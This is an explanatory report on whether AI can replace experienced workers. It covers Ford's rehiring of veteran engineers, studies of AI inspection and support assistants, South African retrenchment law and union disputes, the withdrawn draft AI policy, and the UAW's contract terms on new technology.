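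In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) describe a better-controlled experiment, run in 2021 at a Siemens electronics factory in Switzerland. They asked 48 workers with an average of almost 14 years' experience to judge 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of which showed defects. They randomly assigned each worker to see either a quality score from an AI system or the same score with a heatmap, which colored the area where the AI had detected something unusual.

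| Who judged the boards | Balanced accuracy | Defective boards found |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 95.6% | 92.9% |
| Workers with the AI's score | 88.6% | 82.0% |
| Workers with the score and heatmap | 96.3% | 93.0% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good boards passed and the share of bad boards rejected, so no one can do well just by passing everything. The workers who saw only a score did clearly worse than the AI alone, because they often overruled it when it was right. The workers who saw heatmaps did slightly better than the AI on average, and 73% of them beat it.

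Working alone, the AI made the equivalent of about five mistakes in 200 pictures. Workers with heatmaps corrected 97% of the AI's mistakes on average, but they also overruled 1.4% of its correct judgments, which added nearly three new mistakes and kept their lead small. Experienced people could see where the software had gone wrong, which supports MISA's position. But experience alone was not enough, since workers with the same background did badly when the AI didn't show the reasons for its judgments. Senoner and colleagues did not test any workers without AI, so the experiment doesn't show how well the workers would have done alone.

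General-purpose AI models do worse at inspection than systems built for it. In *MMR-AD*, Yao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave several models a picture of a good product and a second picture to compare with it. On one widely used set of test images, OpenAI's GPT-5 judged 78.7% correctly, against 93% to 96% for five purpose-built systems. GPT-5 found nearly all the defects, but its scores imply that it also flagged about two-thirds of the good items, which would make it useless on a production line. The comparison favors the purpose-built systems because they had learned from many pictures of the same products and the researchers chose their cut-off points to give the best results. OpenAI has since released much stronger models.

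The same researchers then trained a small general model on pictures of other products, which raised its accuracy on those test images from 75.0% to 88.8%. Also giving it a written list of each product's typical defects raised accuracy further, to 91.0%. An experienced inspector could write such a list in a few minutes. In Collins's terms, the list is relational knowledge. The improvement supports Poon's view that Ford's tools needed better information from people who knew the products.

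### An AI assistant that learned from skilled workers

If AI could absorb no tacit knowledge, it should also be unable to pass any on. In the best-known test of this, published in a journal in 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed 5,172 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who helped small American businesses with software problems by chat. A typical conversation took about 40 minutes, most of it spent working out what was wrong.

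In the autumn and winter of 2020–21, the company gave many of the agents an assistant that suggested replies, which they could use, edit or ignore. It was built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Good agents know when to ask another question and how to calm an angry customer, but few could write down how they do it. The developer trained the assistant on past conversations, labeled by how they turned out, and gave extra weight to those of the top performers.

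Agents gained access at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had the assistant with those still waiting for it. The assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average. Less skilled agents improved by 30%, and agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The best agents gained little speed, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

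The results are strong evidence that the assistant had picked up some of what the best agents knew. Weaker agents' messages came to resemble those of stronger agents. Agents also kept some of their gains during outages of the assistant, so they seem to have learned from it. Managers chose who got the assistant first, but a small randomized pilot gave similar results.

A newer experiment, *Generative AI in Action* (2026), found more mixed results at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. An AI assistant shortened chats and raised customers' ratings, but it disrupted the work of top agents, and customers were just as likely to come back within three days. The assistant improved the conversation without solving more of the underlying problems. This is a warning for Ford because a design review can also run faster and satisfy the people involved without making a part less likely to break.

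The assistant also had limits that matter for car design. It helped most with moderately rare problems, which agents did not know well but it still had enough data on. When it had too little data, it made no suggestion, and agents had to work out the answer themselves. Data on flaws in new parts are often too scarce as well. Support agents also learn within an hour or so whether their advice worked, whereas Ford may wait years to learn whether a clip holds.

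### Whether "irreplaceable" is the right word

Cameras already do much of the connector checking at Ford, so it is wrong to call people "irreplaceable" for this work. People still deal with the alerts, but better software would leave them fewer to handle.

The description of human judgment as beyond AI fits design reviews better. Ford tried relying less on its veterans' judgment and was disappointed. No published test shows that AI can foresee failures in new car parts as well as veteran engineers can, though none has measured how well the engineers do it either.

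Progress in other fields makes it risky to say that this will never change. In 2024 Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote that AI had shown "promise" in complex mathematics and programming. AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. This takes judgment about which ideas to pursue, and nobody gave the systems rules for it. But a computer can check a proof quickly, so developers can let an AI system practice on huge numbers of problems and learn from its mistakes. They can't give it the same kind of practice at predicting how a car part will hold up after ten winters of road salt. AI's success in mathematics makes it unlikely that judgment in general is beyond machines, but it is weak evidence that AI will soon be able to judge how a plastic clip ages.

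Many of MISA's members have a different kind of protection, since repairing a car takes manual skill as well as judgment. A technician has to reach a corroded bolt and feel whether it is about to snap. Farley has said Ford's dealerships need 6,000 technicians "on Monday morning", according to Rogelberg. The shortage suggests that machines aren't doing this work yet, though it doesn't prove that they can't.

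Some employers may also keep people for reasons other than skill. *Automatic Visual Inspection for Industrial Application*, a 2025 paper, calls manual checks slow and prone to error but says they still matter in industries with strict standards, where shipping a bad product can be very costly. There, a company or a regulator may want a named person to answer for each decision, even if software makes fewer mistakes. A union can defend that arrangement, but its argument would be about responsibility, not about what AI is unable to do.

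Calling veteran engineers irreplaceable also doesn't establish how many of them Ford needs. If AI did the routine part of a design review, Ford might still need veterans but only a third as many. Most of them would be out of work even though their judgment was as valuable to the company as ever.

### Retiring experts and the training of juniors

Experts retire whether or not AI can learn what they know, and someone has to replace them. Ford's veterans learned to foresee failures by working on many generations of vehicles and seeing what broke. If AI takes over the simpler tasks that new engineers start with, a company may save money for ten years and then find that nobody is ready to run its design reviews.

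This could also make AI worse. In the customer support study, top agents increasingly followed the assistant's suggestions, even though the suggestions made their conversations slightly worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that if the best workers contribute fewer ideas of their own, later versions of the assistant may be less able to solve new problems. A carmaker that used AI in place of young engineers could likewise run out of people who can correct the AI when materials or engines change.

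The same study gives some reason for optimism, because the assistant helped newcomers learn faster. But those newcomers were still handling the conversations themselves. When a machine takes over the task, people may get much less practice. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes a kitchen appliance factory where a robot arm with a camera took over part of the inspection. The time per unit fell from 82 seconds to 61, and operators looked at the product 82% less often. Several said they felt less involved. Looking less often may be a relief for someone who has inspected appliances for 20 years, but a beginner will probably be slower to learn what a bad one looks like.

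Young engineers depend on older colleagues more than support agents do, because engineers wait so long to see the results of their work. A veteran who explains an objection in a design review can teach in an hour what a younger engineer might otherwise learn only from a recall. Ford has its specialists mentor younger staff for this reason, and some critics say the veterans are training their own replacements. But every profession eventually needs replacements, and the important question for the veterans is whether they can stay until they choose to leave.

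Companies have a financial reason to neglect this training. They pay for it now, the benefit comes years later, and by then the engineer may be working for a competitor. It can look cheaper to hire experienced people from other companies. Ford did some of this when it hired from suppliers. That helped Ford, but it took experienced engineers away from the suppliers and added none to the industry.

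This gives unions a stronger argument than the claim that human judgment is irreplaceable. It holds even if AI keeps improving, as long as companies want people who can tell when AI is wrong. It also covers workers early in their careers, whom an appeal to long experience leaves out. But it supports only as many junior jobs as a company needs to replace its experts. If AI lets Ford manage with fewer experts, Ford will need fewer juniors as well.

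## Job cuts in South Africa and what MISA asks for

In its July statement, MISA compared Ford's hiring in the United States with job cuts the company had announced in South Africa the year before. Those cuts followed a fall in orders and had little to do with AI. They are still relevant to the argument over AI because an employer that wanted to replace South African workers with AI would have to follow the same legal procedure. MISA has accused another large company of abusing that procedure. The union has also asked for safeguards on AI, but the government has withdrawn the draft policy that might have contained them.

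### The 474 jobs at Ford's South African plants

In late August 2025, Ford's South African company told unions that it planned to cut 474 permanent jobs: 391 operators at the Silverton assembly plant, 73 operators at Struandale, the engine plant in Gqeberha, and ten administrative staff. Ford also planned to end 141 fixed-term contracts by December, according to Ginindza's *Ford's retrenchment plans spark fears of broader job losses*. SA LabourNews, summarizing a News24 report, put the workforce at 4,535 in Silverton and 749 at the engine plant, so the planned cuts came to about 9% of the permanent jobs there.

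Ford at first said only that it had to "optimise production and respond to evolving market demands". Neale Hill, Ford's president in Africa, gave more detail a month later in Reuters' *Ford retrenchments in South Africa tied to UK tax shift, lower volumes* (2025). In April 2025 the United Kingdom began taxing most double-cab pickups as passenger cars instead of vans. That made them more expensive to own, and European orders for the Ranger fell. The plug-in hybrid Ranger was also selling less well than Ford had hoped. Hill called it expensive and said it contained too few European parts to enter Europe duty-free. He expected the company to build about 100,000 vehicles that year, although it had the capacity to build 140,000.

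American tariffs were hurting other South African carmakers at the time, but Ford told BusinessTech that its local plants do not export to the United States (*Job cuts hit one of South Africa's biggest carmakers*, 2025).

NUMSA, the metalworkers' union, called the cuts an attack on the working class. Its general secretary, Irvin Jim, wanted the state to stop companies that receive its incentives from retrenching workers "at a whim". He also complained that unions had 60 days to find alternatives to a decision that Ford had considered for months. Solidarity, which also has members at Ford, blamed economic pressure, international uncertainty and government policy, and planned to use the talks to find out why sales had fallen so much. The economist Dawie Roodt told The Citizen, for *Numsa calls Ford job cuts 'war on workers'*, that organised labour and the government's economic policies had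 both contributed to the job losses. Neither union mentioned AI in its reported remarks.

MISA later wrote that Ford "retrenched 474 workers", but 474 is the number of jobs in the August notice, before any consultation. The figure came from the unions. *Ford SA to slash jobs*, in Engineering News, notes that Ford did not say how many people its plans affected. Ford offered voluntary separation, so some workers probably took a package rather than being dismissed, and the talks may also have saved some jobs. The number dismissed is unknown because Ford does not appear to have published a final count.

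### What the contrast with the United States can show

MISA contrasted the South African job cuts with Ford's American hiring to warn against sidelining experienced staff, but the two decisions are compatible because they involved different skills. Ford was short of engineers in the United States who could foresee how a part would fail, while in South Africa it had more operators than it needed to build the pickups customers had ordered.

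MISA conceded that the cuts were "not directly tied to automation", which leaves open the possibility of an indirect link. *Daily Maverick* suggested one in an analysis, *Ford's retrenchments reflect broader challenges and uncertainty in SA's automotive sector*. Among the causes of the cuts, it listed R21 billion of investment in automation and advanced manufacturing over five years, since a plant with more robots needs fewer people. It also blamed steel costs, which had risen by up to 25% after a local producer closed its mills, and the risk that American tariffs would ruin suppliers that Ford shares with other carmakers.

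The R21 billion figure probably overstates the investment in automation. The same article mentions R15.8 billion for Ford's local operations and its suppliers' tooling, and R5.2 billion for electrification. These add up to exactly R21 billion, so the total seems to include presses, molds and preparations for the hybrid as well as robots. New equipment may still have reduced the number of operators Ford needs per vehicle, but Hill did not give that as a reason, and a drop in output to about 70% of installed capacity is enough to explain a 9% cut. Robots that weld or lift are also an old form of automation, so their use is little evidence of whether AI can replace judgment.

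MISA would have a stronger case if Ford had lost operators whose experience it later missed, but nobody has published the ages or years of service of the people who left. Bizcommunity's *Ford names Angela Weathers Silverton plant manager* reports that the plant had won a global Ford award for quality by August 2026, so its quality does not seem to have collapsed. This evidence is weak because Ford was judging its own factory and may have counted months before the cuts.

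The contrast would become more useful to MISA if orders recovered. Hill said Ford would keep its capacity of 140,000 vehicles, and the company would probably have to hire operators again to use all of it. If the people it had let go had found other jobs by then, Ford would have to train new ones. That would resemble what happened to its engineering staff in the United States, though an operator's job takes much less time to learn.

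Problems in South African industry explain the cuts better than AI does. In the Parliament of South Africa's *Job cuts expose deepening crisis*, a parliamentary committee grouped them with the closure of Goodyear's tyre factory, which put about 900 jobs at risk, and the steelmaker ArcelorMittal's plan to cut 4,000 jobs. In the two years before Ford's notice, 12 companies in the motor and parts industry closed. TechCentral reported that the trade minister blamed low sales of locally made cars, high imports and low local content.

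### How Section 189 works

South African law lets an employer dismiss workers because of its "operational requirements", which the Labour Relations Act defines as economic, technological, structural or similar needs. South Africans call this retrenchment. Ford's lost orders created an economic need, and a plan to give work to AI would count as a technological one. Section 189 of the Act applies to both and sets out roughly these steps.

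1. **Notice.** An employer that is considering retrenchment must invite the union to consult, or the workers themselves if nobody represents them. The written notice has to give the reasons, the alternatives that the employer considered and why it rejected them, the number and type of jobs, the proposed selection method, the timing and the severance pay. It must also cover any help for those who leave and the possibility of hiring them again.
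2. **Disclosure.** The union can ask for other relevant information. If the employer refuses and the matter goes to an arbitrator or the Labour Court, the employer has to prove that the information is irrelevant.
3. **Alternatives.** The two sides must try to agree on ways to avoid dismissals, reduce their number, delay them or soften their effects. The Act calls this a "meaningful joint consensus-seeking process". The employer has to consider the union's proposals and give reasons for rejecting any of them.
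4. **Selection.** The employer chooses whom to dismiss by criteria that both sides have agreed. If they cannot agree, the criteria must be fair and objective.
5. **Severance.** Each dismissed worker receives at least one week's pay for every completed year of service. Unions can negotiate more, because this is a floor and severance is a compulsory topic in the talks, as Fairbridges, a law firm, explains in *The Employment Laws Amendment Bill, 2025*.

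If the talks fail, the employer can still dismiss the workers. The union can then dispute the dismissals, and the employer has to show that it had a fair reason and followed a fair procedure.

Section 189A adds rules for large-scale retrenchments by employers with more than 50 workers. The number of dismissals that triggers these rules rises with company size, up to 50 for an employer with more than 500 workers, so Ford's plan was far above the threshold. The employer, or unions that represent most of the affected workers, can ask for a facilitator from the Commission for Conciliation, Mediation and Arbitration (CCMA), a state body that handles labour disputes. The employer must then wait 60 days from its written notice before it gives anyone notice of dismissal. Jim complained about this 60-day period. Solidarity expected the CCMA to supervise the talks at Ford.

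After the waiting period, a union has to choose between striking and challenging the reason for the cuts in the Labour Court. Before then, it can ask the court to enforce a fair procedure, and the court can halt dismissals until the employer has consulted properly.

The courts look closely at whether the consultation was genuine. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, describes a case in which the Labour Court accepted that the company Fusion had decided on retrenchments before it consulted anyone. The court also found no evidence of fair and objective selection. But a union has few grounds for a challenge if the employer followed the steps. *Labour Court Rejects Union Bid to Stop Job Losses At Tulbagh Cannery* (Dor, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the court refused to stop job losses at a fruit cannery due to close, because its owner had consulted fairly. Nearly all the employees had by then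 accepted voluntary packages.

### How a union could argue from experience

Section 189 does not require an employer to work out what it will lose when experienced people leave. Minimum severance depends on a worker's pay and years of service, which are poor measures of what the worker knows.

Suppose a dealership retrenches a technician with 20 years' service and later finds that it still needs the work done. It had to pay the technician at least 20 weeks' wages in severance. If it hires a replacement on the same wage who works at half the technician's speed for two years, it also loses 52 weeks' worth of work. The retrenchment notice included only the severance. The lost work will show up gradually, as slow repairs and cars that customers bring back, and the managers may never connect it with the retrenchment.

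A union could use the talks to make the employer consider that cost before it cuts jobs. It could ask the employer to list the tasks that only a few people can do, and propose that those people stay until they have trained someone else. If the employer wanted to give the work to AI, the union could cite Ford's experience in the United States and ask for test results under the disclosure rules, including the faults the system missed and its false alarms.

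Choosing criteria for job cuts is harder for a union. The traditional rule, "last in, first out", protects veterans but removes the younger workers who would have replaced them. Selection by skill lets an employer keep people with rare knowledge but gives managers more discretion, which unions tend to distrust.

Voluntary packages look kinder than dismissals, but a company can lose more experience through them. A package that grows with years of service is worth most to the longest-serving employees, and those with the best skills can most easily find another job. An employer can reserve the right to refuse applications from people it needs, but it cannot safely use age to decide whom to refuse, because the Labour Court has ruled against age discrimination in such schemes, Bizcommunity reported in *'Too old' for severance*.

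Rehiring deserves more attention than unions usually give it. A union can ask the employer to agree to offer new vacancies to retrenched workers first. Under the Act, refusing to rehire a worker in breach of that agreement is an unfair labour practice. The agreement places almost no burden on an employer whose forecast is correct, and it gives both sides some protection if AI turns out to be worse at the work than managers expected. It is less valuable to workers close to retirement, who may not want to return.

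None of this helps much when the work itself has disappeared, as it mostly had for Ford's operators in 2025. If the dealership in the example has lost half its customers, it may never need to hire a successor, in which case it won't lose the 52 weeks of work.

### Changes to the law in 2025 and 2026

On 4 September 2025, about a week after Ford's notice, a new Code of Good Practice on dismissal took effect. It replaced two older codes, one of them on retrenchment, according to the Department of Employment and Labour's *Code of Good Practice* (2025). It includes a standard form for the notice and asks employers to explore alternatives such as remote work or shorter hours, according to *Modernising workplace discipline* (2025) by Fasken, a law firm. The code gives guidance on duties employers already had under the Act. A union can cite it when a notice is vague, but it does not assign a value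 to experience or give anyone a right to keep a job.

The government proposed larger changes in two draft Bills published for comment on 26 February 2026. According to Webber Wentzel's *A considered analysis of the Labour Law Amendment Bill, 2025*, they would double minimum severance to two weeks' pay per year of service, but only for service after the law takes effect. A worker who has 20 years' service on that date and loses the job five years later would receive 30 weeks' pay, compared with 25 under the present rule. Someone who starts on that date and loses the job after five years would receive ten weeks' pay instead of five. Severance would therefore rise by the smallest proportion for the veterans whose experience MISA wants employers to value.

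The Bills would also repeal the provisions that let a union challenge the procedure of a large-scale retrenchment while it is under way. Unions could instead dispute every aspect of its fairness after the dismissals. Webber Wentzel welcomes this, because the existing rules have produced years of confusing litigation. The change would be a loss for a union that wants to keep experienced people in a company. A court may award compensation or even reinstatement a year or two later, but by then some of the workers will have taken other jobs.

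Employees who earn more than a threshold, initially R1.8 million a year, would lose the right to reinstatement in ordinary cases of unfair dismissal. This might affect some senior engineers but probably very few MISA members.

The attorney Zelmari Kern wrote in *Fair on Paper, Fair in Practice* (2026), on PressPortal, that neither Bill had reached Parliament by September 2026 and that the labour department expects them to become law in 2028.

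### MISA's dispute with Motus

MISA has a more direct interest in another retrenchment, at Motus, South Africa's largest group of vehicle dealerships. Around the turn of 2026, Motus cut jobs in its retail division and changed the pay and benefits of many other employees. Neither Motus nor MISA has linked these changes to AI, but the case shows how a retrenchment affects the kind of people MISA represents. Motus also described the affected jobs as mainly administrative or support roles, some of which AI may be able to take over in future.

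The published numbers differ partly because they count different things.

| Number | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 86 | January 2026 | People Motus had retrenched at the end of December, according to MISA |
| Under 2% | January 2026 | Share of roles in the retail division affected, according to Motus |
| 579 | January 2026 | People facing changes to pay and benefits, according to MISA |
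| 232 | February 2026 | MISA members whose terms the Labour Court protected |
| 67 | June 2026 | Former employees hurt by the retrenchment, according to MISA |

Engineering News' *Motus cuts staff numbers at its retail division* gave the figure of 86 before the process was over. Motus said then that it was still looking for alternatives and would finish on 31 January. It may have found other posts for 19 of the 86, which would leave the 67 that MISA mentioned in June. Or MISA may have left out people who settled with the company, or counted only those it was helping. Neither side has explained the difference. MISA also dated the cuts to December in one account and January in the other, perhaps because people received notice in one month and left in the next.

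MISA won part of its Labour Court case against Motus in February. According to the union, the court barred Motus from changing the terms of employment of 232 members without agreement. It refused to stop Motus from consulting those members directly, or to make the company issue a new Section 189 notice before continuing the retrenchment process. Other parts of the dispute were still before the court in June, when MISA said Motus would proceed with its changes to pay and benefits in July.

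MISA accuses Motus of consulting in bad faith and ignoring the union's alternatives. It also argues that Section 189 "was never intended" to help employers raise profits at workers' expense. The Labour Court took a different view in *NUMSA v Chin Lung Electron (Pty) Ltd* (2013), where Judge Cele held that a court will not interfere with a retrenchment based on sound economic considerations, even one meant to improve profits. MISA can still win if it proves that Motus had decided on the cuts before the talks, but it is much less likely to win by showing that Motus could have afforded to keep the workers.

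Growth in the car market also gives MISA's case only limited support. In June the union said that South Africans had bought 51,071 new vehicles in May, 12.8% more than a year earlier. But in January it had attributed the Motus cuts to "the influx of Chinese brands", which was putting severe pressure on dealers. Both claims can be true, since a dealership group can lose customers or profit margins while the whole market grows. Motus also said that its total South African headcount had risen in the second half of 2025, so, like Ford, it was hiring for some jobs while cutting others.

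### MISA's demands on AI

MISA set out its demands in April 2026, when the government published a draft national AI policy. The union asked for retraining funds for its own industry, along with seats for workers on AI ethics boards and clear guidelines against unfair labour practices there. It also asked for training routes into new jobs and AI lessons for young people, and cited Germany and Singapore as countries that had invested heavily in retraining. These demands do not depend on the claim that AI cannot replace people, and retraining funds would be most useful if it can.

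MISA did not say who should pay for the funds or how large they should be. It already includes study benefits in its monthly membership fee, which spreads the cost among workers. A levy on employers who retrench would put the cost on the companies that gain from AI. Retraining only helps if workers can find a job afterwards. A booking clerk whose work goes to a customer service platform might learn to sell cars or order parts, but a dealership needs a limited number of people for either job.

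Seats on ethics boards could give workers early warning of new systems. Under Section 189, a union hears about a plan only when the employer is already considering dismissals, and by then the employer may have bought the software and budgeted for the savings. MISA did not specify whether it meant company boards or a national one. A national board could set general standards but would probably never see a particular dealership's plan. A company board might see it, though one or two worker members could easily be outvoted.

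The guidelines on unfair labour practices that MISA asks for would not affect retrenchments if the term is used in its strict legal sense. In the Labour Relations Act, an "unfair labour practice" means unfair treatment at work, for instance over promotion, training or benefits, while dismissal has separate rules. Such guidelines might stop an employer from letting biased software decide who gets promoted. MISA may have used the phrase more loosely, since it listed both algorithmic bias and job displacement among the risks. If it wants to slow down job cuts, it would do better to ask for changes to the retrenchment code, such as a duty on employers to test an AI system before dismissing the people who do the work.

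### The Digital Workers' Charter

Deputy President Paul Mashatile, whose call for retraining MISA supports, has proposed a broader set of rights. At a training event for unions held by the National Economic Development and Labour Council (NEDLAC), where government, business and labour negotiate policy, Mashatile challenged the country's four union federations to write a Digital Workers' Charter. According to MISA, which attended the event, the charter would rest on four principles:

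- a right to retraining
- data sovereignty
- "digital dignity"
- human oversight of all automated systems

Mashatile did not define these terms in the published remarks. Data sovereignty presumably means that workers would have some control over the information employers collect about them. This could matter in practice for Ford's specialists, whose job includes using what they know to improve the AI. A charter could give such workers a say in how a company uses their recorded advice, or a share of what the company earns from it. Mashatile did say that workers must share in productivity gains.

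Mashatile wanted a guarantee that no worker would be "managed or dismissed by an algorithm alone". Most employers could accept this without changing their plans, because a manager who decides to replace 50 clerks with software has not left the decision to an algorithm. The guarantee would protect a delivery driver whom an app suspends automatically, but it would not have saved any of the jobs at Ford or Motus, where people decided on the cuts.

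Mashatile asked the union federations to draft the charter but did not promise a law. The charter would bind employers only if the federations got its terms into collective agreements or persuaded Parliament to pass them.

### What became of the draft AI policy

MISA addressed its demands to a draft AI policy that the government withdrew after 16 days. The government published the draft on 10 April 2026 and gave the public until 10 June to comment. The news site News24 then found that several of the academic journals cited in the draft did not exist, ITWeb reported. At least 10% of the draft's academic references were fictitious, according to DLA Piper's *Withdrawal of South Africa draft AI policy* (2026). The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April, saying that the failure had "compromised the integrity and credibility" of the draft, according to *Minister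 announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) by SAnews, the government's news service.

Malatsi thought the most plausible explanation was that AI had generated the citations and nobody had verified them, according to Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026). The case is a good argument for human oversight, and in some ways a clearer one than Ford's, because there is little doubt about what went wrong. But it isn't evidence that long experience is irreplaceable, because a simple program or anyone with a library catalogue could have found the false references.

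Cabinet approved the withdrawal in June so that officials could rework the policy (SAnews, *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy*, 2026), and a notice in the Government Gazette of 12 June made it formal. The new version has taken longer than the government promised. In late October the drafting team was working to a 30 November deadline, and the policy was due before Cabinet by March 2027 (van Rooyen, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*, 2026). The public will not see it until Cabinet approves it for comment (Whitehead, *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*, 2026). MISA had worried in April that the government would miss its deadlines and leave workers exposed while companies moved ahead.

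Members of Parliament have not seen the new draft either. *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that in November the officials responsible told the communications committee they had no mandate to brief it, and that committee members discussed whether South Africa should have a dedicated AI Act instead of a policy. An Act could impose duties on employers, which a policy cannot do by itself, but it would take longer to write and pass.

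MISA does not have to wait for either. It could ask the employers in MIBCO, the industry's bargaining council, for retraining money, early notice of AI systems or a right to return for retrenched workers. The current wage deal runs until August 2028, so the next obvious opportunity is nearly two years away unless employers agree to separate talks on AI.

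## What other unions have said

MISA may be the only union that has publicly drawn a lesson from Ford's hiring of veteran engineers. The United Auto Workers (UAW), which represents Ford's factory workers in the United States, does not appear to have commented on it. The UAW's argument about AI also differs from MISA's. Its president, Shawn Fain, assumes that AI will be able to do much of the work and wants workers to share in the companies' gains.

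### Remarks that only look like reactions

No other union's statement on the hiring has come to light, though one could easily have appeared in a newsletter or speech that the press did not cover. Some articles may give a different impression. In the Fortune piece about Ford's "gray beards", Rogelberg quotes Fain saying "We are in a fight for humanity". Fain said this on 16 June 2026, eight days before Ford's press call. Rogelberg wrote that the speech came earlier that month, but a hurried reader could mistake the quote for the UAW's opinion of the hiring.

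*Ford Engineers Beat AI, and Unions Are Finding Their Groove* (Wilk, Putre and colleagues, 2026) is a roundup of separate news stories in the trade magazine IndustryWeek. Ford's engineers and the unions appear together in its headline.

Other union leaders spoke at the convention where Fain gave his speech. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, called for stronger protections against AI. Atle Høie, general secretary of IndustriALL, a global federation of industrial unions, talked about solidarity across borders. Both spoke the week before the rehiring story broke, so neither was responding to it. South African unions criticized Ford's 474 job cuts in 2025, but not over AI.

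### Whom the UAW represents at Ford

The UAW has about 400,000 members, according to Jacobin's *UAW’s Convention Doubled Down on the Union’s New Direction* (2026). Wayne State University's *Ford workers ratify historic 2023 UAW contract with 69.3% support* reports that the union's main contract with Ford covers about 57,000 of them. These hourly workers include inspectors. Workers in one skilled trade in the contract, "Inspector – Tooling and Layout", measure parts with precision equipment. The inspectors Ford added at Kentucky Truck Plant were probably UAW members too, because the union represents workers there.

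Few of Ford's design engineers belong to the UAW. The union's separate contract for salaried staff covers test drivers, nurses, laboratory workers, aircraft maintenance staff, supply clerks and one body engineering unit, which dates from 1970 (UAW, 2024).

The UAW's closest connection to Ford's technical specialists is the small body engineering unit. In 2023 Ford agreed to add 25 engineers to it over the life of the contract. In a summary for its salaried members, the UAW (2023) called this a 30% increase, which implies that the unit had about 80 people. Ten of the 25 were to join in the first two years, when Ford was also building up its group of specialists, so a few people may belong to both. But most of the 350 specialists must work outside the unit.

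The UAW also promised in the salaried contract not to organize supervisors or other representatives of management. The promise might not exclude the specialists, because mentoring a younger engineer is different from having the power to hire or discipline one. If the UAW won the right to represent another group of Ford's salaried employees, the existing contract would automatically cover them.

The UAW may have said nothing about the specialists because it represents so few of them, though this is an inference. Other possible reasons are that Fain was about to face four or five challengers in a union election, and that a story about AI disappointing Ford fits poorly with a warning that AI is a grave threat to jobs. But the UAW also had good reason to comment, because Ford's cameras check UAW members' work and many news reports said that Ford had replaced inspectors.

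Under the UAW's deal for the body engineers, Ford agreed to hire at least one replacement for every two members of the unit who leave. This limits how fast the unit can shrink, but it may not prevent the loss of experience that Poon described, because the new hires may never meet the veterans they replace. A union that wanted to preserve what the veterans know would also need to negotiate a period when the two groups work together.

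### Fain's case on AI

Fain called AI and humanoid robots a "profound threat" in the convention speech, according to the Miami Herald's *UAW's Shawn Fain warns of AI threat*. Fain argued that workers produce far more than they used to, partly because of AI, but their wages have not risen to match, so companies are keeping gains that workers helped to create. If AI goes on being "an accessory to that crime", Fain said, "it has to be stopped."

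That last demand depends on what companies do with the money. Fain added that in a just society workers who create more value "see more of the benefit". Fain also warned in the speech that companies would use AI to make a shrinking workforce "work harder, faster, and longer hours", until the technology was in charge and workers had lost their dignity. Keyter of MISA also appealed to dignity.

Fain compared AI to the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), the 1990s trade deal between the United States, Canada and Mexico. He said NAFTA destroyed millions of jobs despite promises of shared prosperity, and that AI could "finish the job". The comparison is useful for thinking about who benefits, since a country can get richer while its factory towns get poorer. It is less useful for thinking about how jobs disappear, because a union can try to organize the workers at a factory that moves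 to Mexico, but there may be nobody to organize when software takes over a task.

In the reported remarks, Fain gave no figures for how much AI had raised productivity in car plants. The argument is incomplete without them, because the share that workers can claim depends on the size of the gain. New robots or a simpler vehicle design can also raise output per worker, and a union may deserve a share of those gains too, but they have little to do with AI.

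Neither Fain nor Shuler set out specific policies or bargaining demands. The UAW's (2026) own account of the day does not mention AI. It reports that delegates raised strike pay to $550 a week and committed $100 million to organizing and bargaining. People's World's *UAW's Fain sets agenda for political activists* gives a better idea of what sharing the gains could mean. At a UAW political conference in Washington, Fain named four aims: adequate wages, secure pensions, public health insurance for everyone, and time off. Time off relates most directly to AI, because an employer that saves labor with software can shorten the working week instead of cutting jobs.

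Fain had also lobbied on AI in Washington in April 2026. FOX 2 Detroit's *AI in the auto industry* reports that Fain and other labor leaders demanded safeguards, but does not list them. Hoodline's *Detroit Union Chiefs Sound Alarm* (2026) gives three demands:

- notice before an employer introduces AI
- the right to bargain over how the employer uses automation
- publicly funded retraining for workers who lose their jobs to it

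Hoodline labels its article AI-assisted and credits FOX 2 for much of it, but FOX 2's written story contains none of these details. A union could plausibly make these demands, but the list is less certain than the visit.

During the visit, Fain appeared with Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who had introduced legislation to stop or slow construction of AI data centers. This approach differs greatly from the three demands. Fewer data centers would limit how much AI any company could use, whereas notice and bargaining rights would let a carmaker install AI on terms workers had helped set.

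### What the contract says about new technology

UAW members at Ford already have some of what Fain asked for in Washington. The UAW (2023) published the changes to its main Ford contract, including a letter in which Ford makes several promises about new technology. If Ford wanted to put cameras at a station where UAW members check connectors, it would follow roughly this procedure.

1. **Notice.** Ford tells the local union in writing, in advance. It has to do so when a technology is new to the plant, and when a more advanced version or a new use of it would affect union members' work significantly.
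2. **Information.** Ford describes the equipment, what it is for, when it will arrive and how it may change members' work.
3. **Training.** The two sides look for training that members will need to do the new or changed work.
4. **Disputes.** If they disagree about who should do the work or how jobs will change, local managers and the union's committee try to settle it. If that fails, the union can take it into the formal grievance procedure, starting at the second stage.

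A national committee with members from both sides also discusses technology that Ford is developing. Since 2023, the contract has required it to meet every month instead of just periodically.

In the one promise that mentions vision systems by name, Ford agreed that such technology would not shift work that UAW members normally do to employees outside the union. If a camera took over checking connectors, for example, Ford could not then give the remaining job of checking the camera's alerts to a salaried engineer.

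But that promise only covers work that passes from one person to another. If the camera alone does the checking, the work has not gone to anyone outside the union. The local union could still raise a dispute because the camera affects its members' responsibilities, but the letter does not give it a veto. The union also agreed to help change job practices to achieve "full utilization of the new technology".

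The contract is stricter about surveillance. Ford agreed not to use computers to set production standards or to support disciplinary action. In 2023 the UAW won a similar limit on cameras for its salaried members. Without such limits, managers could use the fault log from a system like MAIVS to count each worker's mistakes, which would give workers a reason to want the cameras to fail.

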